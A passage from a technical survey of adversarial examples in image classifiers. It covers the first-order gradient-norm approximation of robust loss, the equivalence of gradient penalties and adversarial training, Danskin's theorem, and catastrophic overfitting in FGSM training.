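For example, suppose all the data lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the sign of x₁ determines the true class. A classifier with the score x₁ + tx₂ classifies both points correctly for any t. But its boundary is 1/√(1 + t²) from each point, which is 1 for t = 0 and about 0.1 for t = 10. When t = 10, the perturbation (−0.01, −0.1) moves the first point to the boundary, though its true class is still obvious.

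Petersen and Zech prove a general version for two linear classifiers, one true and one learned. The shortest step across the learned boundary moves the input towards the true boundary by the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. If the step doesn't reach the true boundary, the moved input is an adversarial example. A large angle therefore allows adversarial examples even if the original input is farther from the learned boundary than from the true one.

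Tilting the boundary is compatible with the first-order formula. Raising t in the example keeps the boundary flat and the clean loss unchanged but lengthens the gradient, so the robust loss given by the formula increases. Tilting therefore helps explain why a gradient might be large, which the original argument attributed to the number of inputs.

In the linear experiments, strong regularisation moved the boundary towards the one that assigns each image to the class whose average image is nearest, and the adversarial perturbations became larger and more meaningful. It is less clear how to prevent tilting in a deep network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that stronger weight decay in a vision transformer compressed its internal representation into fewer effective dimensions, and argues that this can make a network more vulnerable.

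### Are networks linear enough?

A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space and changes slope at the borders between them. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every such border along a straight line. They took the linear explanation of adversarial examples to mean that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in the same region, and tested this.

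The line between an image and its adversarial example usually crossed many of the network's linear regions, and more of them than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of measurements on normally trained networks, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. This also limits where a theorem of Petersen and Zech applies, because it extends the argument for linear classifiers to a ReLU network on the condition that the image's own region contains the adversarial example.

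But the number of regions doesn't measure how much the gradient changes. A circle drawn with a thousand short line segments has many borders, but its direction hardly changes at any one of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the explanation only needs the gradient to stay roughly constant along the line. So they also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients in the regions along the line, and found an average deviation of more than 250%.

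That is a more serious problem for the formula, but it still doesn't measure the formula's error. Only the gradient's change along δ contributes to the remainder r(δ), so the gradient can change greatly in other directions without affecting r(δ).

The loss gradient that FGSM uses can grow a lot even when the classifier is perfectly linear. With logistic loss, it grows about 75-fold as the margin falls from 5 to 0, although the linear score explains exactly why the attack works.

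The success of iterative attacks is another sign of curvature. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that PGD beats FGSM, which is hard to account for with the linear explanation. If the loss were linear over the whole budget, FGSM's single step would already find the worst perturbation, and further steps would gain nothing. PGD's advantage shows that FGSM misses part of the robust loss, but not how much of the vulnerability a single gradient captures.

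Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer regions along the same lines. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected that models would need to be more non-linear to resist attacks. A more linear network can resist them too if its gradient is small, because the formula penalises the size of the slope, whether or not the slope is constant.

### Why small perturbations suffice: theory from 2025 and 2026

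Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist, according to Salvatore and colleagues and to Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. The theory closest to the first-order formula concerns networks with random weights.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study random convolutional networks that classify inputs by the sign of a single output. They prove that, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step changes the predicted class with probability at least 0.95. The L2 length of the step is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on the input dimension. A length of 1, spread evenly over the image, would change each value by 4.6 intensity levels in a 3 × 32 × 32 image, but by only 0.66 in a 3 × 224 × 224 image.

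The core of the proof is a first-order argument that keeps the curvature under control. With high probability:

- The output at the clean input is at most a in absolute value.
- The gradient of the output there has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least 2C/3. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. The full proof shows that a single straight step also works. For random networks of this kind, the near-constant gradient that Sotoudeh and Thakur looked for exists.

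The perturbation can't be shorter by more than a constant factor, because even a single random linear neuron requires one of this length. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that don't widen much, and a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers ReLU networks of any width, but it only proves that an adversarial example exists, at a larger distance, and doesn't give a way to find it. Neither result accounts for how training changes the weights.

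Other theories attribute adversarial examples to the data. If the images of each class were spread fairly evenly over the space of all possible images, almost every image in high dimensions would lie close to a decision boundary, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this premise by estimating the volume that each class occupies. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, so the theoretical lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example fell below zero and guaranteed nothing. They had to generate most of the images for this estimate by altering a few hundred or more originals per class, so the exact volumes are uncertain. They leave open whether the data or the architecture makes larger images easier to attack.

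Salvatore and colleagues study the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. In a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. They argue that the set therefore fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, down to about 250.

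The causation may partly run the other way. They sampled each set by starting from random noise and climbing the gradient until the network was confident. If a network is easy to fool, a small step is enough, and the samples keep almost all the dimensions of the noise. Their simplified model puts a random point at a squared distance of about 50 from a set that extends in every dimension. A perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain why such small perturbations work.

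Gorton and Lewis instead attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then activate one feature by making small changes to many others. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed the robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they report only that adversarial training changed superposition, so it remains uncertain whether reducing superposition would make a practical network more robust.

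## Which training methods amount to the same gradient penalty?

Training on FGSM images, training on L2-perturbed images and adding a gradient penalty to the loss all have nearly the same effect when the perturbation budget is small. To first order, each minimises the clean loss plus a penalty that grows with a norm of the input gradient. Researchers proposed them separately between 1991 and 2016. The methods differ in which norm they penalise, how heavily they weight it and how they compute the parameter update.

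### Double backpropagation

The oldest method predates research on adversarial examples in neural networks. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term to the usual loss that grows with the network's sensitivity to its input. Their motive was accuracy on new data. As Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, explain, a network that generalises well shouldn't change its output when the input changes slightly. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) gives the classical form of the method as a squared penalty:

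L(x) + λ‖g‖₂².

Double backpropagation is named for its two backward passes. The first computes the input gradient g, and the second differentiates the penalty Σᵢ gᵢ² with respect to the parameters. For a single parameter θⱼ, that derivative is 2Σᵢ gᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ. Writing out every ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ for a network with 316 million parameters and 3,072 inputs would take almost a trillion numbers.

According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), current software records the first backward pass as a computation of its own, reduces the result to a single number and backpropagates from that number. This second backward pass avoids forming the matrix of second derivatives.

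### Mixing clean and attacked images

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted average of the clean loss and the FGSM loss,

αL(x) + (1 − α)L(x + ε sign(g)),

with α = ½ in all their experiments. To first order, the FGSM loss is L(x) + ε‖g‖₁, so the average is

½L(x) + ½(L(x) + ε‖g‖₁) = L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁.

The penalty has weight ε/2 because only the adversarial half of the average contributes to it. Mixed training at budget ε therefore matches the robust loss at budget ε/2, but only to first order. For L = x₁² + x₁x₂ at (1, 2) with ε = 0.1, the clean loss is 3 and the FGSM loss is 3.52, so their average is 3.26. The penalised loss is 3.25, and the robust loss at half the budget is 3.255.

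Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same result for every norm. Averaging the clean loss with the loss at the worst perturbation of size ε penalises the dual norm of the input gradient g with weight ε/2. For an L2 budget, this gives L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₂. They identify this case with double backpropagation, which is slightly inaccurate because the original penalty squares the norm and therefore acts more strongly on images with steep gradients.

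### A family indexed by the norm

Lyu and colleagues turned their family of penalties into training methods, one for each Lp budget. For p = ∞, the attack is FGSM. They train only on the perturbed images, so the penalty has the full weight ε. They estimate that this roughly doubles training time.

They preferred p = 2. Apart from their objection that the L1 penalty depends on the coordinate axes, they disliked the L∞ penalty that comes with p = 1, because it acts only on the largest gradient entry. They also argued from the next term of the expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. They approximate H by ggᵀ, the matrix with entries gᵢgⱼ, so the loss at the perturbed image becomes

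L(x) + ε‖g‖₂ + ½ε²‖g‖₂².

The trace of ggᵀ is also ‖g‖₂², so the last term looks like the term ½ε² tr(H) that Gaussian noise adds to the average loss. On this view, training with p = 2 includes much of the effect of training with noise.

The resemblance depends on the loss curving only along the gradient. This is true in logistic regression, but even there ggᵀ can badly underestimate the curvature. The exact H is eᵐ times ggᵀ at margin m, or about 148 times at a margin of 5. In a deep network the loss can also curve in other directions, which affects the average loss under noise but not the loss at the adversary's perturbation. The resemblance is therefore a weak reason to prefer p = 2.

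The test errors don't settle the matter either. The table includes the 0.84% that Goodfellow and colleagues obtained with mixed training.

| Network | Dataset | No gradient penalty | p = ∞ | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.94% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| Convolutional maxout | MNIST | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| Small convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 12.93% | Not tested | 12.28% |

MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the gaps between p = ∞ and p = 2 are six and two images. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger maxout network five times, its error ranged from 0.77% to 0.83%, also a gap of six images.

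Lyu and colleagues tested robustness only with Gaussian noise. On MNIST with noise of standard deviation 0.3, the p = 2 penalty reduced the maxout network's error from 2.42% to 1.29%. The first-order effect of random noise averages to zero, so this test is weak evidence of whether the network would resist an attack.

### Robust optimisation and other allowed sets

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, arrived at almost the same procedure from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that still work under the worst errors in the data. They give each training image an uncertainty set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for it. Training alternates between moving the image to the point in this set where the linearised loss is highest and updating the parameters once at that point.

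If the adversary may use any perturbation εu with u in some set U, which need not be a norm ball, the first-order penalty is ε times the largest g·u over U. Shaham and colleagues use this to explain an earlier method, the manifold tangent classifier, which assumes that images lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface and penalises changes in the output only along it. If an L2 adversary has to stay on the surface, the penalty depends only on the part of g along the surface. For g = (3, 4) and a surface that runs along the first axis, the penalty is 3ε instead of 5ε.

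This penalty doesn't limit how steeply the network's output changes in directions that lead off the surface. Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to the kind of tilted boundary this allows, so the penalty would probably do little against an adversary who can leave the surface.

To test their procedure, Shaham and colleagues used one-step L1, L2 and L∞ attacks to collect images that fooled a normally trained network. They then retrained the network with each norm and measured its accuracy on the original test set and on the collected images.

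| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, collected | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| L1 | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| L2 | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| L∞ | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

The normal network scores zero by construction, and images that fool one network are an easier test for another than a fresh attack. But the retrained networks also did better against new FGSM attacks computed from their own gradients. L∞ training did better here, whereas p = 2 did slightly better in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues. Such rankings depend on the budget chosen for each norm, so neither result is good evidence that one norm is better in general.

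### Why the parameter updates agree

Two objectives can have similar values but different gradients, and training follows the gradients. Fortunately, the gradients agree here too. Suppose that the loss has continuous second derivatives. Differentiating L(x + δ) with respect to the parameters, while holding δ fixed, gives

∇_θL(x + δ) ≈ ∇_θL(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ∇_θgᵢ,

with an error that shrinks faster than the budget. For FGSM, δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ), so the sum is ε Σᵢ sign(gᵢ)∇_θgᵢ. This is the parameter gradient of ε‖g‖₁, provided that no gᵢ is zero. For the L2 perturbation εg/‖g‖₂, the sum is the parameter gradient of ε‖g‖₂.

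For the one-parameter loss θx², the input gradient is 2θx. With θ = 1, x = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first-order formula gives θx² + 0.2θx, whose derivative with respect to θ is 1.2. At the attacked input, x = 1.1, the derivative of θx² with respect to θ is 1.21.

An ordinary update on an attacked image therefore approximates an update on the penalised loss without computing any second derivatives.

### DataGrad

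Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, turned this agreement into an algorithm. Their objective, DataGrad, is

λ₀L₀(x) + λ₁R₁(g₁) + … + λₘRₘ(gₘ),

where gᵣ is the input gradient of a loss Lᵣ, and Rᵣ is any function that measures its size. The losses can differ, so one can train a network on several tasks and penalise the gradient of only some of them. With a single loss L, a single penalty R and λ₀ = 1, each update works as follows:

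1. Backpropagate at x to get the parameter gradient ∇_θL(x) and the input gradient g.
2. Differentiate R at g to get a direction u, which is sign(g) for the L1 norm and 2g for the squared L2 norm.
3. Form the attacked image x + φu, where φ is a small step size.
4. Backpropagate at x + φu to get the parameter gradient there.
5. Subtract the clean parameter gradient from the attacked one and divide by φ, which approximates the parameter gradient of R(g).

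Adding λ times this result to the clean gradient gives the update direction

(1 − λ/φ)∇_θL(x) + (λ/φ)∇_θL(x + φu).

Every such update combines a clean gradient with an attacked one, and the ratio λ/φ determines the method.

| λ/φ | Weight on clean image | Weight on attacked image | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Normal training |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | Mixed training, as in Goodfellow and colleagues |
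| 1 | 0 | 1 | Attacked images only, as in Lyu and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues |
| 10 | −9 | 10 | A penalty stronger than any average of the two losses can give |

On MNIST, a network trained with the L1 version of DataGrad had 83.74% accuracy against FGSM with a step of 0.1, compared with 10.83% after normal training and 30.05% with L1 weight decay. The version with the squared L2 norm helped much less. One likely reason is that its perturbation, 2φg, shrinks with the gradient, whereas the L1 version's perturbation, φ sign(g), always has the same size.

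The experiments also show a limit of the equivalence. Ororbia and colleagues trained three networks with the same L1 penalty weight, λ = 0.01, but with φ set to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. These networks minimise the same objective to first order, but their accuracies were 54.3%, 85.3% and 94.2% respectively on images perturbed with a step of 0.1 to fool a different network.

The next term of the expansion, ½λφ uᵀHu, may explain this. It penalises curvature along the attack direction, with a weight that grows with φ. Training on a few strongly attacked images can therefore give a very different network from training on many weakly attacked ones, even if the first-order penalties are equal.

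### Danskin's theorem

All these methods except double backpropagation treat the perturbation as a constant in the update, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem explains why one can ignore this dependence, which seems to complicate the derivative, as *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) points out.

Let φ(θ) now stand for the robust loss. Suppose that the allowed set is closed and bounded and doesn't depend on θ, and that ∇_θL(x + δ) exists and is continuous in both θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then φ is differentiable at θ and

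∇φ(θ) = ∇_θL(x + δ*), with δ* held fixed.

To see why the two gradients must match, keep δ* fixed and change the parameters. The robust loss can't fall below the loss at δ*, because δ* is still allowed, and the two are equal at the starting parameters. The gap between them therefore has its minimum there, so its gradient is zero. (The full theorem is needed to show that φ is differentiable at all.)

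For example, take the linear loss w·x with w = (3, 4) and an L2 budget of 0.1. The worst perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), and it adds 0.5 to the loss. If the second weight rises to 4.1, the old perturbation adds 0.508. The new worst perturbation adds 0.508035, so the adversary gains only 0.000035 by reacting to the change in weight.

The omitted term is the product of the input gradient and the movement of the worst perturbation, δ*. Under an L2 budget, δ* can move only along a sphere, at right angles to the gradient, so the product is zero. Under an L∞ budget, the product is typically zero because δ* stays in its corner. Ororbia and colleagues overlooked this when they argued that the term is generally nonzero because δ* usually lies on the edge of the budget, where the input gradient is not zero.

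The theorem also applies to the linearised loss, whose maximum is L(x) + ε‖g‖_*. The parameter gradient of this maximum is therefore the gradient of L(x) + g·δ with δ fixed at the worst perturbation. So the agreement between updates for the L1 and L2 penalties holds for every norm, wherever the worst perturbation is unique.

### Does the sign function hide the adversary's reaction?

The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so Goodfellow and colleagues thought that gradient descent on the FGSM objective couldn't anticipate how the adversary would react to new parameters.

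By Danskin's theorem, if an attack uses the worst perturbation, the way that perturbation changes with the parameters has no first-order effect on the loss. FGSM finds the worst perturbation for the linearised loss, not the true loss, but this makes little difference when the budget ε is small. For instance, if an L2 perturbation rotates as the parameters change, it moves at right angles to g, the input gradient at the clean image, by an amount proportional to ε. The input gradient at the attacked image also differs from g by an amount proportional to ε, so the effect on the loss is of order ε². The zero derivative of the sign function therefore gives the correct update to first order in ε.

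Goodfellow and colleagues also tried differentiable perturbations, including adding a scaled gradient, and found that they regularised the network much less. If the scale is a constant c, no budget fixes the length of the perturbation cg, so it changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply, and the training gradient has to account for how the perturbation changes. To first order, the loss at x + cg is L(x) + c‖g‖₂², so differentiating through the perturbation recovers double backpropagation. Holding the perturbation fixed would give only half of the penalty's gradient.

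At larger budgets, a network can still learn to resist FGSM without resisting stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images, but 0.0% of images attacked with seven-step PGD. Training had made FGSM's perturbation much weaker than the worst one within the budget, even though no derivative passed through the sign function.

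### When several perturbations are equally bad

At a kink, where several perturbations δ attain the maximum, Danskin's theorem gives only the slope of the robust loss in each direction h, which is the largest value of h·∇_θL(x + δ) over those perturbations.

Stepping against the parameter gradient at one of the worst perturbations can fail to lower the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a counterexample to the inference by Mądry and colleagues that such a step always lowers it. Their proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the robust loss, but at a kink, moving the opposite way may not lower it.

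Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the parameter gradients there are (1, 1) and (−2, 1). A small step of −t(1, 1) lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 2t but raises it at the second by t, so the robust loss rises. A step in the direction (0, −1) would lower both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the best direction depends on all the worst perturbations.

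*Finding Actual Descent Directions* proposes a method that approximates this direction using several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the method increased robustness faster than PGD early in training, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. PGD remained better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and current theory can't explain why.

For the linearised loss, ties arise only for special gradients, such as one with an entry of exactly zero under an L∞ budget.

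PGD may not find the maximum of the real loss, so *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region. If it is the only maximum there, the update lowers the robust loss against an adversary confined to that region.

### An adversary that moves the whole dataset

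Bai and colleagues, whose adversary shares one budget across the dataset, measure that budget with the Wasserstein distance. If each input moves by δ and keeps its label, the cost of the move is

(E‖δ‖ᵖ)^(1/p),

where E is the average over the data. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other. Here p describes how the adversary's budget is shared between images, and it is separate from the choice of perturbation norm. At p = ∞ the cost is the largest single move, which gives back the usual budget for each image.

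For p > 1 and a small distance ρ, the leading increase in the average loss is

ρ(E‖g‖_*^q)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The derivation applies Hölder's inequality twice, once within each image and once across images:

E[g·δ] ≤ E[‖g‖_*‖δ‖] ≤ (E‖g‖_*^q)^(1/q)(E‖δ‖ᵖ)^(1/p).

The adversary attains this bound by moving each image in its own worst direction, by a distance proportional to ‖g‖_*^(q−1).

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, derive first-order corrections of this kind to both the optimal value and the optimal solution for a broad class of problems. They use the results to approximate square-root Lasso coefficients and to propose robustness measures for neural networks.

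Suppose that two images have gradients with dual norms of 1 and 3, and that ρ = 0.1.

| Order p | Move of the flatter image | Move of the steeper image | Rise in the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.224 |
| Approaching 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At p = ∞, the adversary can't move one image further by moving the other less. At p = 2 it can, and the same movement raises the loss three times as much on the steeper image. The adversary still moves the flatter image a little, for the same reason that an L2 adversary doesn't put its whole budget on the steepest coordinate.

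The formula excludes p = 1 because long moves can still matter there even when ρ is small. With ρ = 0.01, the adversary can move all of the data by 0.01 or 1% of it by a distance of 1. It could therefore send a few images to distant points where the loss is much higher, and the gradients at the original images contain no information about those points. At p = 2, the same ρ lets the adversary move only 0.01% of the data that far.

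The case p = 2 also links the squared penalty of double backpropagation to the robust loss. With perturbations measured in L2, the leading term is ρ√(E‖g‖₂²), and Drucker and Le Cun's penalty averages to λE‖g‖₂², which contains the same average without the square root. The parameter gradients of the two penalties point in the same direction and are equal when λ = ρ/(2√(E‖g‖₂²)). In the two-image example, this λ would be about 0.022.

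## How well does the formula predict the worst-case loss of a trained network?

The size of the input gradient predicts quite well which of several similar networks an attacker will fool most often, at least at small perturbation budgets. It is less reliable as an estimate of the robust loss. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the formula's accuracy depends on how the network was trained, and training on one-step attacks can make the formula very inaccurate within a few hundred batches.

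### The direct test on CIFAR-10

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested the first-order approximation in their CIFAR-10 comparison of L1 and L2 gradient penalties. The networks had six convolutional layers with 64 channels each, followed by a linear layer. The team trained some networks with a gradient penalty, some on a mixture of clean images and one-step L∞ or L2 attacks, and others on seven-step PGD attacks. They tried a range of strengths for each method, then attacked every network using PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 intensity levels.

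Gradient penalties and PGD training gave nearly the same curves for average gradient norm, vulnerability and clean accuracy once the training budgets were on the common scale ε_∞d^(1/p). A gradient penalty acts only on the slope at the clean image, while PGD searches the region around it, so the two should have produced different networks if the loss curved a lot within the budget. Networks with the same average L1 gradient norm were also about equally easy to fool, whichever method had produced them.

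A gradient penalty that treats the gradient differences between all pairs of classes alike, however unlikely the classes are, gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at high strengths. FGSM, L2 attacks and DeepFool, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, gave quite different levels of vulnerability, but the relation between vulnerability and the gradient norm had the same shape for all of them.

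### Ranking networks versus predicting the loss

The formula seems to rank networks correctly but underestimate the rise in loss by a constant factor. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues divided the average rise in loss under a PGD attack by the attack's budget. If the formula were exact, the result would equal the average of ‖g‖₁. It was about twice that, even though the budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range. The true gap may be larger, since PGD can miss the worst perturbation.

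The gradient at the clean image is therefore only about half as large as the gradients around it. The team suggests this may be why training with PGD protects better than training with one-step attacks. The ratio stayed fairly stable during training, so a correction factor might work for a given type of network. The link between the rise in loss and the drop in accuracy was less stable, and differed between the epochs with the lowest test loss and the end of training.

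### From 0.5% of the pixel range to 8/255

The CIFAR-10 comparison is weak evidence about a budget of 8/255, which is 6.3 times as large as the budget used there. If the remainder grows with the square of the budget, as its bound allows, the error relative to the penalty also becomes 6.3 times as large. An error of 5% of the penalty would grow to about 31%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) provide evidence at larger budgets in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 and attacked each network at its training budget. Training on FGSM images worked about as well as training with ten-step PGD up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4/255 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Above these budgets, the two methods' results diverged.

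At 8/255, FGSM training still worked for about the first twenty epochs. During that time, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy within the budget. It was about 0.95, close to the 1 that a linear loss would give.

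Both results concern the gradient's direction, so they don't measure the formula's error. A one-step attack can be nearly optimal even where the formula is very inaccurate. For example, if the gradient keeps its direction but grows steadily to twice its length between the clean image and the attacked one, FGSM still finds the best perturbation, but the loss rises by 1.5 times the predicted amount.

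Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measured the formula's error as the average gap between the loss on FGSM images and the clean loss plus ε‖g‖₁. On the training images, this gap stayed negligible throughout training with a multi-step attack, but in FGSM training it jumped when the network lost its robustness to PGD.

### Small gradients without robustness

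The formula fails worst when the gradient at the clean image is tiny but the loss nearby is high, as with the flat part of the hinge loss or a confident network trained with cross-entropy. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the cross-entropy gradient's norm is often 0.00001 or less when a classifier is confident, and can be as large as 1 when the top two labels are nearly tied.

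Confidence can also change without any change in robustness. If you multiply all of a network's class scores by 10, every image keeps its label and the same perturbations fool the network. But *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that the cross-entropy gradient on correctly classified images vanishes as the multiplier grows. The table shows the effect for a linear two-class model with logistic loss, where the margin is 2 and the adversary can lower it by 3.

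| | Original scores | Scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.127 | 0.000000002 |
| First-order formula | 0.485 | 0.00000006 |
| Exact robust loss | 1.313 | 10.000 |

The predicted robust loss falls almost to zero while the actual loss rises nearly eightfold. Gradient norms are therefore a fair way to compare networks only if the networks are similarly confident. The CIFAR-10 comparison used a single architecture, which probably made it fairer.

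Tiny gradients can also make attacks fail. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough gradient rounds to zero and its sign gives PGD no direction to move in. The network then looks robust because the attack misses adversarial examples that exist, a problem called gradient masking. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) therefore proposes using a ratio of score differences as the attack's loss, since the ratio stays the same when all scores grow by the same factor.

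One check for masking is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change the image. With an L∞ budget of 255/255, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, a ResNet-20 was still 16% accurate at this budget against an iterative attack on the cross-entropy.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that their analysis may not explain why networks with masked gradients are vulnerable. They add that other researchers had already broken the leading defences based on masking, by using differentiable approximations of the networks to construct attacks.

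### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also appear by accident during training. In the experiment of Andriushchenko and Flammarion at 8/255, the network trained on FGSM images suddenly changed around epoch 23:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. It would also explain why Mądry and colleagues' network withstood FGSM but not PGD. An alignment of 0.05 means that the gradients at two nearby points are almost at right angles, so the gradient at the clean image no longer points toward high loss.

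FGSM training lowers the loss at one corner of the allowed box, chosen using the gradient at the clean image. While the loss is nearly linear, that corner is close to the worst one, so lowering the loss there protects the network. But training can also reduce the FGSM loss by curving the loss surface until the gradient points to a corner where the loss is low. Further training on FGSM images then does little to make the network robust.

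The collapse occurs even in a very small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer and four filters at a budget of 10/255. One filter became an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. On a clean image, its outputs were mostly negative, so the ReLUs blocked them. Slight noise made nearly half of them positive, which added terms to the gradient and changed its direction. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

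A common remedy is to start FGSM from a random point in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this helps mainly by shortening the average perturbation, because the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. At 8/255, a random start gives perturbations about as long as plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. When they stopped training before any collapse, the two methods reached almost the same robust accuracy, 45.60% and 45.35%, compared with 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. The random start only delays the collapse, and at 10/255 it also ended with 0% robust accuracy.

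Other methods keep the loss nearly linear without shortening the perturbation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the image itself prevents the collapse, and attributes this to better local linearity rather than to more varied training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalises low gradient alignment directly. It kept FGSM training stable even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long. Related methods penalise the curvature of the loss (CURE) or its deviation from a linear function (LLR and the method of Li and Yu).

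### Concentrated gradients and an adaptive norm

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, connect the collapse to the shape of the gradient. They propose that it happens when a few coordinates dominate the gradient but the L∞ attack still moves every coordinate equally. Their measure of concentration is a participation ratio,

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)²,

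which is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and d if all entries have the same magnitude. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation is √(PR₁/d). For g = (0.5, −2, 0, 1), PR₁ is 2.33 and the angle is about 40 degrees. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio fell sharply around the time of the collapse.

Their remedy is to train on the worst Lp perturbation, with a separate p for each image:

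1. Compute the input gradient g and its angle to the FGSM perturbation.
2. Shrink this angle by a small fraction β, usually between 1% and 10%, and let τ be the cosine of the result.
3. Set q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR₁) − 1)/ΔH, which approximately gives the Lp perturbation at the reduced angle, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.
4. Perturb the image with the Lp formula and update the parameters as usual.

Here ΔH is the entropy gap, Σᵢ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ − (1/d) Σᵢ ln ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁ is each coordinate's share of the L1 norm. Adding a small constant to each |gᵢ| avoids taking the logarithm of zero. When β = 0, q = 1 and the attack is FGSM.

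*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast training methods using the same architecture and training schedule. There, the adaptive method reached 46.77% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 37.28% for FGSM training, and took 2% longer. Mehouachi and Jabari raised the adaptive method's accuracy to 49.62% by adding a noisy start and a penalty on differences between the scores at the start and end of the attack step. With the same additions, ordinary FGSM training collapsed in one of three runs.

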